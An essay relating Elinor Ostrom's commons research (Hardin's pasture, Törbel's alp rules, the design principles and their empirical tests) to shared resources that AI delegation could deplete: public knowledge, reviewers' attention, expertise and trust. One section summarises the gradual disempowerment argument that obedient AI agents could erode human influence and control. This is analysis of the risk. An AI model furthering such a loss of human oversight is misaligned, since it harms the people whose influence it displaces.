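# Ostrom's commons research and the shared resources that AI delegation wears down

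## The tragedy of the commons, Ostrom's answer and the question AI raises

A common-pool resource is one where it is difficult to exclude users and where whatever one user takes leaves less for others. Fishing grounds, irrigation water, forests and mountain pastures are the usual examples. The people who take from the resource, such as fishers, irrigators and herders, are called appropriators, and the work and money that create, maintain or restore it are called provision. Social scientists have spent more than five decades asking why some groups of appropriators ruin the resource they share while others keep it productive for centuries.

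Most of that research responds to one of two works. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin published an essay arguing that free use of a shared resource ends in ruin. In 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom published a book about communities that had avoided ruin, and in 2009 she became the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in economics. Her findings now interest people outside farming and fishing. Swissinfo's *The Swiss mountain village that inspired a Nobel Prize and digital governance* reports that open-source advocates at the Mozilla Foundation want to apply the principles behind a Swiss farmers' contract of 1483 to shared digital resources. Artificial intelligence is another reason to return to this work. People and firms increasingly hand tasks to AI systems that each serve one user, but some of the effects fall on resources that everyone shares.

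### Hardin's pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is mainly about population growth. Hardin illustrated his argument with a shared pasture, an idea he took from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Any herder may graze any number of cattle on it. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Hardin put the herder's gain at nearly +1 and the herder's share of the damage at "only a fraction of -1", but did not take the calculation further.

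Suppose that ten herders share the pasture, and that one extra animal brings its owner 1 but destroys grass worth 3, a loss that all ten share equally. The owner's share of the loss is 0.3, which leaves a gain of 0.7. The other nine lose 0.3 each, so the group as a whole is 2 worse off. Any herder does 0.7 better by adding an animal than by not adding one, whatever the others do. But if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 3, or 0.3 for each of the ten animals, and so ends up 2 below the starting point. A herder who foresees this and holds back still loses 0.3 for each animal that somebody else adds.

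More generally, let *n* be the number of herders, *b* the owner's gain and *c* the total cost. Adding an animal pays the owner whenever *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, and it harms the group whenever *c* is greater than *b*. Private and common interest therefore conflict for every cost between *b* and *n* times *b*. With ten herders and a gain of 1, that means any cost between 1 and 10. With a thousand herders the upper limit is 1,000, so a larger group leaves room for far more wasteful acts that still pay the person who commits them. (On a real pasture the cost of each further animal would rise as the grass thinned. The constant 3 is a simplification.)

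Hardin wrote that a shared pasture might work well enough for centuries while war, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and animals low. The trouble starts once those limits disappear. He also applied this reasoning to pollution, where users put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner bears only a small part of the damage from untreated waste but would pay the whole cost of treating it.

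Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience because he thought people who respond to them give way to people who do not, so over time the appeals select against the conscientious. He instead proposed private property for resources that owners can fence, and coercive laws or taxes for air and water. In the example, a herder who owned a separate plot and bore the whole cost of 3 would not add the animal, and neither would a herder who faced a tax above 0.7. Hardin summarized his approach as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", which leaves open who does the coercing. But by 1978, according to Ostrom, he saw only two alternatives, "a private enterprise system" and "socialism", and thought that change would need whatever force could make it last.

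One criticism concerns Hardin's psychology. Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama Of The Commons*, point out that his analysis rests on strict self-interest, while a rival tradition in sociology and anthropology had always assumed that people take account of their group. A more damaging objection, which applies even if herders are selfish, is that Hardin described open access, where anyone may use a resource and no rule limits use. Later researchers used "commons" to mean a shared resource together with the community and rules that govern it. The anthropologist Robert Netting (1993), in *Unequal Commoners and Uncommon Equity*, noted that European community grazing lands were never open access and lasted for centuries without apparent degradation. Hardin later narrowed his wording, writing in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, that an "unmanaged commons" ends in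 ruin.

None of this refutes the arithmetic. The prediction has done fairly well where access really is open, and Ostrom accepted that many observers saw it confirmed in the collapse of ocean fisheries and the clearing of tropical forests. But the historical record undermines the assumption that a shared resource is open to all, and with it the conclusion that rescue has to come from outside.

### A third possibility

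Ostrom (1990) opens *Governing the Commons* by criticising policy advice. Some analysts called state control the "only way" to save shared resources, while others said the same of private property. She tested both claims with a small game between two herders. Each earns 10 if both respect the meadow's limit, and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other earns -1. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn 0.

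A government agency that fines every overgrazer 2 would solve the problem if it never made a mistake, because overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour would then be worth 9 instead of 11. But if the agency judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time, it misses some overgrazers and fines some innocent herders. Restraint beside a restrained neighbour is then worth 9.4 on average and overgrazing 9.6, so both herders overgraze again, and now they pay fines as well as ruining the meadow. In Ostrom's calculation, the agency has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to help at all, even without counting the cost of running it.

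Dividing the meadow has its own difficulties. Rain may fall on one half this year and the other half next year, which can ruin a herder whose land is all in one place. Fences cost money. And it is hard to say what a private plot of fish or flowing water would be.

Her alternative was a contract that the herders write themselves. Before any animals go out, they agree on equal shares of the meadow and split the cost of an enforcer. Either can refuse, so neither can do worse than under open access, and the deal is worth making as long as each herder's share of the enforcement cost stays below 10. The herders also know more about the meadow than a distant agency does, because they use it every year and can see what the neighbour is doing. Ostrom presented this as one way among several.

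Field studies provided the evidence that people actually build such arrangements, since a game can show only that they are possible. From the mid-1980s Ostrom and her colleagues collected case studies by historians, anthropologists, engineers and others, and coded them in a database. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, she recalled spending weeks looking for specific rules that long-lived systems had in common, without finding any. Irrigators in one Spanish town auctioned water, for example, while those in another took turns. She then looked for general features that the successes shared and the failures lacked, and called them design principles.

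### Törbel

The first case in the book is Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately. They share ownership of the high summer pasture (the alp), forests, waste land, paths and irrigation works. The rules for the alp are old and unusually well documented.

Netting (1976) reports in *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* that 22 residents of Törbel formed an association on 1 February 1483 to regulate the alp, the forests and the waste land. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to any of them, and existing members decided whom to admit. In 1517 the village also limited each citizen's summer herd on the alp to the number of animals he could feed through the winter. Winter fodder came from a family's own hay meadows, so a herder could add the profitable extra animal Hardin describes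 only if he already had the hay to keep it.

The wintering rule does not by itself guarantee that the total herd will be small enough for the alp, since better hay harvests would raise everyone's quota. Late marriage, celibacy and emigration also helped by holding the population down until the nineteenth century. The owners watched the grass closely too. They walked up on Sundays to look at their cows, and poor pasture soon led to less milk and cheese.

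The rule was easy to enforce. All the cows went up to the same few herdsmen, and the village had to count them at once anyway, because each family's share of the cheese depended on how many cows it sent. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the quota, keeping half of the money. The cattle owners met every year to elect officials and organise the upkeep of paths, corrals and springs. Ostrom reports that the land was not overgrazed and stayed productive for many centuries. Netting found the wintering rule still in force in the 1970s, and in a footnote he offered it as a direct answer to Hardin.

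Netting found that the villagers of Törbel had bought, sold and mortgaged private land since the Middle Ages, which suggests that they kept other land in common by choice and not because nobody had thought of privatising it. The common land was land that yields little per hectare, yields it unreliably, gains little from improvement and has to be worked over a large area by many people. Fencing the alp into private parcels might have used up much of the profit. Across Valais, 95 per cent of the alpine pasture was communal, and Tobias Haller and colleagues describe Swiss commoners' organisations that have managed pastures and forests for several centuries.

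### The eight design principles

Ostrom found seven of the principles in all of her long-lasting cases and the eighth in the larger and more complex ones.

| Design principle | What it requires | The rule in Törbel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. | Only citizens have grazing rights, and buying land confers none. An agreement of 1519 set the borders of the communal land. |
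| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use suit the place, and people who take more also contribute more. | The wintering rule ties each herd to its owner's hay. Owners usually owe work or fees in proportion to the cattle they send. |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. | All citizens vote on the village statutes. |
| 4. Monitoring | The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them. | A local official enforces the quota, and owners inspect the herd on Sundays. |
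| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. | Törbel imposed fines. The clearest rising scale comes from Japanese mountain villages, where penalties ran from a little cash or sake to banishment. |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. | The village code of 1531 covers the settlement of disputes. |
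| 7. Recognition of the right to organise | Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. | The archives hold no record of a lord or bishop contesting the villagers' rights to the alp. |
| 8. Nested layers | In larger systems, small bodies handle local matters within bigger ones. | The alp association works within the village, the canton and the Swiss federation. |

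The principles support one another, and the fourth and fifth are especially important. Theorists had expected nobody to volunteer as a monitor, since the monitor does the work and everyone benefits. Ostrom answered that most users will keep a promise of the form "I follow the rules as long as nearly everyone else does". People who have made that promise need to know what the others are doing, so they gain useful information by monitoring. That promise also explains the low fines that had puzzled her. A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed and shows everyone else that cheats get caught, without making an enemy of a neighbour who is having a bad year.

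Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" in 1990 and declined to say that every one was necessary. Other researchers have since tested it against many more cases. The settings had more in common than their rules. Populations were stable, people expected their grandchildren to farm the same plots, a good reputation was worth having, and no sharp differences in wealth or ethnicity split the group.

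### When every AI system does what its user wants

AI delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system that acts on one user's behalf. That user, whether a person or an organisation, is the system's principal. Much AI safety research is about how to make a system do what its principal intends. The question here is whether shared resources can still wear down even if that research succeeds completely.

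Hardin's pasture suggests that they can. If each of the ten herders had a perfectly obedient agent instructed to raise its owner's income, each agent would weigh a gain of 1 against a cost of 0.3 and add the animal, as its owner would have done. An agent that held back for the sake of the other nine herders would be failing its principal. The loss of 2 comes from a conflict between principals, which the agents' obedience does not remove.

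Delegation could also make things worse by reducing the effort each act takes. Suppose the effort of tending the extra animal subtracts 0.8 from the herder's gain. Adding the animal would then leave the herder 0.1 worse off, so the herder doesn't add it. If an agent does the same work and only 0.05 is subtracted, the herder gains 0.65, and the pasture takes the full damage. Human effort had been an unwritten limit on grazing, much as war and disease were in Hardin's account.

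In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to human influence as a whole. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems need human labour and thought to function, which gives people leverage even when nobody is trying to use it. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to care whether they are educated and willing to cooperate, while one funded by oil has less reason to. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect to oil revenue.

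Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives this process. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that delegates, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Each decision to delegate makes sense for whoever makes it but slightly reduces how much the whole system depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from human interests even if every AI system does exactly what it was asked. They also doubt that one social system can keep another in check. For instance, if the state redistributes AI wealth to people who have lost their wages, those people become dependent on the state even though it no longer depends on them.

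This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, and Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure whether human influence is declining. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share the assumption that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Ostrom's work suggests another gap, which is that people can change the incentives they face. Hardin's herders had an incentive to overgraze, but the people of Törbel changed theirs. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that growing economic power would be used to turn policy and opinion against such efforts. That may be right, but it is a claim about how particular institutions fail, and it is easier to examine for one resource at a time than for civilisation as a whole.

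Three shared resources are good candidates for commons that AI delegation could wear down. One is public knowledge, the articles, answers and explanations that people publish for anyone to read and that AI systems also draw on. Another is human expertise. A firm that gives its beginners' work to an AI system saves money now, while the loss of future experts falls partly on other employers and the public. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to cut back on training in anticipation of automation. The third is trust, the readiness to take a message, a review or a job application at face value. Each sender of convincing machine-written text can exploit that trust, and all senders together can use it up. These resources are different kinds of good, and the comparison with a shared pasture does not fit them all equally well. Their users also differ from the 22 residents who met in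 1483, since most of them will never meet and many will act only through their agents.

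## How well the design principles are supported

Ostrom built her list of principles from case studies, so those same cases cannot test it. Later research on fisheries, forests and irrigation is the place to check the principles first, before applying them to public knowledge or trust. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book that were relevant to the principles, whether or not the studies mentioned them.

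### The 2010 review

Cox and colleagues first scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical papers were less supportive, averaging 2.33, than the 82 studies with evidence, which averaged about 3.9.

The more detailed studies yielded 77 cases, each covering one or more communities and the resource they managed. Cox and colleagues marked a case as a success if the study's author reported good long-term management of the resource and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. They left the outcome blank if it was ambiguous. They also marked each principle as present or absent, or left it blank if the author said nothing clear about it. Where their own impression differed from the author's, they followed the author.

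They also split three principles in two. Clear boundaries became separate boundaries around the users and the resource. The principle about local conditions became one part saying that the rules should fit the place and another saying that what users get should be in proportion to what they put in. (In one irrigation system in the Peruvian Andes, every farmer works on the upkeep in proportion to the land he irrigates.) Monitoring became one part saying that there should be monitors and another saying that they should be accountable to the users. That makes eleven parts, of which the table shows six.

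| Part of a principle | Successes and failures with it | Successes and failures without it | Supporting cases per opposing case | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 and 1 | 2 and 8 | 11.7 | 0.79 |
| Benefits are proportional to contributions | 11 and 1 | 1 and 9 | 10.0 | 0.82 |
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 and 8 | 2 and 22 | 5.3 | 0.69 |
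| Somebody monitors | 32 and 10 | 3 and 18 | 3.8 | 0.59 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 and 7 | 4 and 12 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| Nested layers | 27 and 13 | 4 and 7 | 2.0 | 0.26 |

A case supports a principle if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. For accountable monitors that makes 27 + 8 = 35 supporting cases against 1 + 2 = 3 opposing ones, a ratio of 11.7. The effect size, phi, runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the principle separates successes from failures perfectly). Let *a* and *b* be the successes with and without the principle, and *c* and *d* the failures with and without it. Then

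φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

For accountable monitors this is 214 divided by about 270, or 0.79. (For proportional benefits Cox and colleagues printed 0.63, but their own counts work out at 0.82, which is the figure in the table.)

The ratios make the weaker principles look better supported than they are. Most of the communities succeeded and most had nested layers, so even if nesting had nothing to do with success, about 29 of its 51 cases would count as supporting, a ratio of 1.3. The observed ratio of 2 is not much higher. An association at least this strong would occur by chance about 6.5 per cent of the time, which is above the customary 5 per cent threshold that the other ten parts all met.

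Ten of the failures had monitors, so monitoring alone is not enough to prevent failure. But only one failure had monitors who answered to the users.

### Blanks, judgements and the choice of cases

The result for accountable monitors uses only 38 of the 77 cases, and the result for proportional benefits uses only 22. About twenty more cases with the opposite finding would cancel the second result, and 55 cases are missing from it. There is little reason to think the missing data are random. A researcher explaining why a village succeeded will probably mention guards who answered to the villagers, but a researcher explaining a failure has less reason to mention such guards, since they don't help explain it. So the cases that would count against the principle may be the most likely to go unrecorded.

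The results also depend on how cases are coded. An earlier version of the review, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), covered 112 studies under somewhat different coding rules. It found 44 cases supporting the conflict resolution principle and 2 against it. A year later the count was 32 to 10, which cut the ratio from 22 to 3.2. The ratio for accountable monitors hardly changed (49 to 5, then 35 to 3), which is a reason to trust that result more than the others.

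A team at Arizona State University later tried to reproduce the 2010 review by recoding the 69 cases on irrigation, fishing and forestry, with three readers for nearly every case. Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues (2016) report in *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons* that the review had not stated its criteria for including cases, and that most sources described a single point in time, which makes "long-term" success difficult to judge. The readers also disagreed. They agreed most on boundaries and least on nesting, where one group of three scored −0.27 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). If readers can't agree on whether a community has nested layers, the correlation between nesting and success will be weak even if nesting matters a great deal. Single cases suggest that nesting sometimes does matter. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale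 Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, attribute the weakening of a fishery's local management to missing links between levels.

AI could read far more case studies than any team of graduate students, but it may not help when the studies leave out information about a principle. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* compares human readers with language models on the same papers. One question was how a community monitored its fishery. The human answer was mostly "indiscernible", while the answer from GPT-4, now an old model, was "various marine resource management methods". An answer like that would lead to a principle being marked as present when the information was missing.

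Selection bias is a further worry, though perhaps a smaller one than it first appears. The review does include failures, among them 30 of the 63 cases it could use for user boundaries. But a commons that collapsed before any researcher arrived left no case study, and Cox and colleagues did part of their searching in the library of Ostrom's own workshop at Indiana University. Studies that openly discuss Ostrom's principles were slightly less favourable to them than studies that never mention them, scoring 3.60 against 3.97, although the difference is within the range of chance. If her admirers had been finding what they hoped to find, one would expect the studies that discuss her principles to score higher.

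The term "success" is more problematic. The political scientist Eduardo Araral objected in 2014 that the review had specified it badly. Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold replied in *Design principles in commons science* (2016). They corrected what they saw as factual errors but conceded that the field lumps different outcomes together and struggles to separate interdependent variables.

### Principles in combination

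Communities tend to have many of the principles or few, so a correlation for any one of them partly reflects the rest. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, used the 69 recoded cases to look at combinations. They also set a stricter test of success, under which the resource had not deteriorated and the users were free of serious conflict and distrust. By that standard 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed. The successes had 8.7 of the eleven parts on average and the failures 4.3. Among communities with fewer than six parts, 30 per cent of the irrigation systems, 20 per cent of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. With more than nine, the figures were 86, 83 and 100 per cent. (The readers judged success and the principles from the same texts, so knowing that a community had done well may have helped them see more principles in it.)

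Baggio and colleagues then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks across cases for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. No single part of the principles was enough for success. The parts that best distinguished successes from failures were the fit between rules and place and the proportion between benefits and contributions, followed by graduated sanctions. The new readers coded proportional benefits in 51 of the 69 cases, which reduces some of the worry about blanks for that part.

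The exact recipes deserve much less confidence. Only 27 cases had the complete information the method needs, while eleven parts that can each be present or absent allow 2,048 combinations. Baggio and colleagues became less confident in any particular recipe when they repeated the analysis, first counting every blank as absent and then counting every blank as present. All 69 cases also came from the 2010 review, so the analysis interprets the old evidence better but adds no new cases.

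### Cause and effect

Guards and healthy forests could be correlated because guards protect forests, or because healthy forests earn enough to pay for guards. Cox and colleagues also report evidence of the opposite pattern, from a study of 95 community-managed forests in India in which Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition. Their explanation was that villagers hire guards, and fine people more often, once a forest is already in trouble. In a survey taken at that point, monitoring would look harmful even if the guards were helping the forest recover. These two biases push in opposite directions, and data from a single point in time cannot show which is larger.

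Ostrom's successful groups may also have shared another trait that produced both the principles and the success. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in 1992 that each group was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors", whose members could all hurt and help one another. Members of such a community would find it easy to write rules, watch each other and settle quarrels. If Singleton and Taylor are right, a group without that background could adopt all eight principles and gain little. In *The Commons*, a review of the field, Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023) raise the same doubt when they ask whether outsiders can make a commons or only find one.

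Random assignment deals with both problems, because chance decides which communities get the institution. In coordinated trials in six countries, researchers introduced community monitoring in 400 randomly chosen places and left another 347 as a comparison. According to UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County), the monitors tracked groundwater in Brazil, surface water in Chinese cities and forests in Liberia, Uganda and Peru, where they received satellite alerts of new clearing through a phone app. In Costa Rica, the sixth country, they tracked water. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a summary from the research network behind the trials, reports that monitoring significantly reduced use of the resources and left users better informed and more satisfied.

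This is probably the best causal evidence for any of the principles. It also bears on the question of making or finding, since outsiders introduced the monitoring and most of the communities took it up. But the trials tested one principle over about a year, in places where people already lived beside the resource, so they provide little evidence about the full set of principles or about groups of strangers. The Ugandan research also found that protecting one forest pushed some of the cutting into nearby forest that nobody was monitoring, so measuring success only inside the boundary can overstate the gain to the wider resource.

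### Fuzzy boundaries and unequal power

Critics have objected to the boundary principle more than to any other. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access to some areas as the need arises. The critics want the principle to allow for borders that shift and rights that weaken with distance, though they don't defend open access. The figures give them some support, because clear boundaries around the resource have an effect size of only 0.31, compared with 0.69 for clear boundaries around the users. Defining who may use a resource therefore seems to matter more than defining its limits. Araral would reject the comparison. Ratajczyk and colleagues report his argument that Ostrom meant enforceable property rights and never intended to separate the two kinds of boundary.

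The complaint about power is harder to test with this kind of data. A village may have an assembly in which everyone can vote while a few families or officials make the decisions. Cox and colleagues describe a Tanzanian village where every resident belonged to the assembly meant to govern the grazing land, but the assembly was too weak to do it. In Maharashtra, India, three communities had formal graduated sanctions, but only the successful one enforced them. A reader with only a short description could easily mark the relevant principle as present in each of these places.

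Success can also hide inequality. Agrawal and colleagues cite many studies in which men control the resource while women have less access to it, face harsher penalties and do much of the upkeep. A forest might be in excellent condition because the poorest households had lost the right to gather firewood there, and the 2010 review would have counted it as a success. The stricter standard that Baggio and colleagues used would detect this only if those households had protested or lost trust and the original author had recorded it. The low scores of the theoretical papers are therefore less reassuring for Ostrom's defenders, because objections about power will look merely abstract as long as case studies leave power out.

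### What a new kind of resource would require

Even a solid correlation among fisheries and forests mainly helps predict what will happen in other fisheries and forests. Applying a principle to a different kind of resource requires knowing why it works and whether it would work the same way there. Cox and colleagues explain the principles in general much as Ostrom explained monitoring, by saying that people can trust others when they are less uncertain about what those others will do. They recommend reading the principles as raising the odds of success without guaranteeing it, and they leave open whether the principles hold for systems much larger than a community.

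In a case from Peru, farmers water one section of their land at a time. This saves water and lets everyone see how much each farmer takes, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Appointing an official inspector where nobody could see the water would formally satisfy the monitoring principle but lack the visibility that made monitoring effective in Peru.

The physical nature of the resource also matters. Baggio and colleagues found that clear rules about who may take part were more important where the resource moves around, as many fish do, and that monitoring was more important where it stays put, as in a forest or a canal. Even similar resources can need different treatment. Cox and colleagues point out that tradable permits limited sulphur dioxide well in the United States but may work less well for carbon dioxide, although both are air pollutants.

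Accountable monitoring seems to need three things to work. Someone has to be able to see users taking from the resource. The monitor needs a reason to report it honestly, such as depending on the resource or its users for a living. And the report has to reach people whose own restraint depends on what others do. A website's log meets the first condition because it records visits by crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically. But the log won't restrain anyone unless somebody can tell who runs the crawler and that operator has something to lose by being caught.

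## What kind of good is being eroded

When a cow grazes on the alp at Törbel, less grass is left for the other cows, but a crawler can copy a web page without changing it for the next reader. It helps to know what, if anything, crawlers take away before working out how to monitor them.

### Four types of goods

Economists long divided goods into private goods, which markets could supply, and public goods, which needed a government. In the 1970s the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom replaced this division with one based on the two properties that define a common-pool resource: subtractability (how much one person's use leaves less for others) and excludability (how easily an owner or a group can keep people out). These two properties give four types of goods, which *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) illustrates with these examples.

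| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to exclude people | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, libraries | Public goods: sunsets, common knowledge |
| Easy to exclude people | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers | Toll goods: day-care centres, country clubs |

Both properties are matters of degree. A club's golf course is barely subtractable on a wet Tuesday and very subtractable on a sunny Saturday.

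The type matters because it affects what can go wrong. A baker or a club can turn away anyone who doesn't pay. A public good can't be used up, but people can benefit from it without contributing (free-riding), so too little of it gets made. Common-pool resources have the same problem and can also be overused. A remedy that works for one type may be useless for another. A quota on cattle protects grass from overgrazing, but a quota on people watching the sunset would be pointless because watching doesn't use it up. According to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (Rayamajhee and Paniagua, 2021), researchers in the Ostroms' tradition therefore treat the type of good as the "analytical entry point" for choosing institutions.

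### How knowledge can run down

Ostrom's table lists common knowledge as a public good. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, argues that overuse therefore cannot destroy knowledge, because a teacher loses nothing when a pupil learns. He prefers a comparison with ten guards on night duty. If one naps, the city is probably safe, but if all ten do, the result could be disastrous. On this view, the danger to knowledge is that people stop doing the work that produces it.

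Pollock is right about knowledge in the strict sense. But Hess and Ostrom divide information into ideas, the artifacts that express them (a book or a web page) and the facilities that store and provide those artifacts (a library or a network). Ideas are the only one of the three that a person can always use without leaving less for others. A printed book serves one reader at a time, and a server can handle only so many requests at once, which is why the table lists libraries as a common-pool resource. Hess and Ostrom (2005), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, add that new technology can bring overharvesting and congestion to a resource whose physical character had long been stable, and they cite the effect of chainsaws on forests.

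Public knowledge can therefore run down by at least four routes, although no reader ever uses up a fact.

The case closest to Hardin's pasture is the withdrawal of something scarce. Suppose the volunteers who review contributions to a free software project can check 40 a week. If 30 arrive and 20 of those are good, all 20 get through. Now suppose AI systems raise the total to 120, of which 20 are still good, and nobody can tell which ones without opening them. The volunteers can check only a third of the contributions, so they find about 7 good ones. Each sender has taken time that another sender needed, although nobody has damaged the software.

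Pollution can also wear down a shared resource. Hardin counted ugly advertising signs among the pollutants, along with sewage and radioactive waste, so his idea needs only a small extension to cover false or worthless text. The political scientist Margaret McKean lists "any environmental sink over time" as a common-pool good. A sink absorbs waste, like a river that can break down a certain amount of sewage. Readers who correct mistakes on a website do a similar job, and they can handle a few false answers a day but not thousands.

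Pollution is also a withdrawal, since it uses up the capacity to clean. It deserves separate treatment because the remedy differs. Hardin pointed out that private property deters overgrazing but favours pollution, because a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream has trouble seeing why he has no right to muddy it. Similarly, a publisher that owns a website may fill it with machine-written pages, while much of the harm falls on people searching the web.

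Pollock's sleeping guards are an example of a third route, failure of provision, in which people who used to answer questions, write articles or train beginners stop doing so. Free-riding is only one possible reason. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker note in *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* that users of a shared resource do not always face the choice of Ostrom's two herders. In an assurance game, each person wants to contribute if the other does and to hold back otherwise. A volunteer who enjoys answering questions in a busy forum but would leave a deserted one is in roughly that position. A small loss of volunteers could then lead to a large one, and evidence that others were staying would do more to keep the remaining volunteers than a penalty for leaving.

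Finally, an owner or a government can enclose what was open. Hess and Ostrom described information that had once been free becoming private, encrypted or restricted. The ideas survive, but the public loses the use of them. Pollock dislikes the comparison with the enclosure of common land, partly because he thinks land enclosure probably did more good than harm, and partly because it treats knowledge like a physical good. He is right that enclosure can have benefits, since charging readers may be the only way to pay for an archive's upkeep. But the difference between knowledge and land makes enclosure look worse. An extra reader costs an archive almost nothing, so shutting that reader out is more wasteful than keeping one more cow off a crowded pasture.

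One route can lead to another. If crawlers overload a website, its owner may require a login, and volunteers who wanted to help everybody may then leave. When an AI system answers a question in a private conversation, the loss is a failure of provision, since a question asked in public might have produced an answer for everyone. This is easy to mistake for enclosure, but the AI's answer was never public.

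### Stock and flow

A fishing ground holds a stock of fish, and the catch is a flow out of it. The stock lasts as long as fishers take no more than it replaces naturally. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker distinguish between appropriation problems, which concern how users divide the flow, and provision problems, which concern the stock. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* makes a related distinction between congestion within one period and overharvesting that destroys the stock. Crawlers that slow down a website cause congestion, and the site speeds up again when they leave. A groundwater basin beside the sea may not recover so easily from heavy pumping, which lets salt water in and ruins the basin as a store of drinking water.

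An archive of answers also has a stock and a flow, but reading takes nothing out. Let *S* be the number of useful answers in the archive, *F* the number that people add each year and *d* the share that goes out of date each year. Next year's stock is then

*S*′ = (1 − *d*)*S* + *F*,

and it settles at *F*/*d*, where additions just replace losses. With 100 new answers a year and a tenth of the stock going out of date, the archive holds 1,000. If contributions fall to 50 a year, it will eventually shrink to 500, but it still holds 950 after one year and about 795 after five. A visitor might notice little at first, although half of the renewal had stopped.

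The equation includes neither the number of readers nor the number of crawlers. They affect the stock only if their activity changes *F*, for instance because people who get their answers from an AI system stop visiting the site and so never answer anyone else's questions. This limits the available remedies. Fishers can protect a stock by taking less, which Gardner and colleagues call demand-side provision, while irrigators have to work to keep a canal clear, which is supply-side provision. Taking fewer copies of an archive would preserve answers only if it also brought contributors back or kept them from leaving.

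### Who may use the resource

The type of good is separate from the property regime, which is the set of rights that people hold over the good. A government, a firm, a community or a single person can own a common-pool resource, or it can have no owner. Hess and Ostrom distinguish open access from common property, where a defined group has the right to keep others out.

Gardner and colleagues discuss a Sri Lankan fishing village where the regime changed a great deal while the good stayed the same. In the early twentieth century the villagers took turns with about 20 jointly owned nets. In 1933 the government allowed outsiders to buy shares in the nets, and it failed to enforce its own limit on the number of nets. Then a new road and an ice factory opened up the market, and the price of fish rose about fivefold. By 1971 the fishers owned 100 nets where 20 to 30 would have been enough, and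 each net was used an average of seven times that year. The fish were a common-pool resource throughout, but the village had lost control over who could fish, and much of the damage was money wasted on nets.

Ownership is also a bundle of rights that different people can hold. Hess and Ostrom list the rights to enter, to take units of the resource, to manage it, to exclude others, and to sell or lease the rights to manage and exclude. On a question-and-answer website, for example, anyone may be free to read and copy, while moderators manage the contributions and a company keeps the right to shut people out or sell the site. Whether reading is open is therefore a separate question from whether writing is.

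A good's type can change. Rayamajhee and Paniagua argue that it depends on institutions and is open to dispute. For example, when a website gets better at blocking crawlers, its archive becomes less of a public good and more of a toll good, because excluding users is easier.

### Six resources

The table applies these distinctions to six things that AI delegation affects.

| Resource | Type of good | Main route of depletion | Open or governed access |
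|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of existing answers | Public good, because reading an answer leaves it there for everyone else. | Enclosure. Copying cannot empty the archive, but its owner can close it. | Reading is often open. Owners and moderators govern changes. |
| Flow of new answers | Public good once published, but volunteers make it from their own time. | Failure of provision. | Anyone may benefit. The site's rules govern who may contribute and how. |
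| Attention of volunteers and reviewers | Common-pool resource. An hour spent on one submission is lost to the rest, and reviewers often have to open a submission before they can reject it. | Withdrawal. | Often open, because anyone may submit. Some groups set limits. |
| Reliability of what people find online | Public good for readers. For publishers it works as a common-pool sink that absorbs only so much bad material. | Pollution. | Open across the web as a whole, governed within some sites. |
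| General trust | Close to a common-pool resource. Honest messages leave it intact, but each deception makes people warier of everyone. | Pollution. | Open, since nobody can admit or expel senders in general. |
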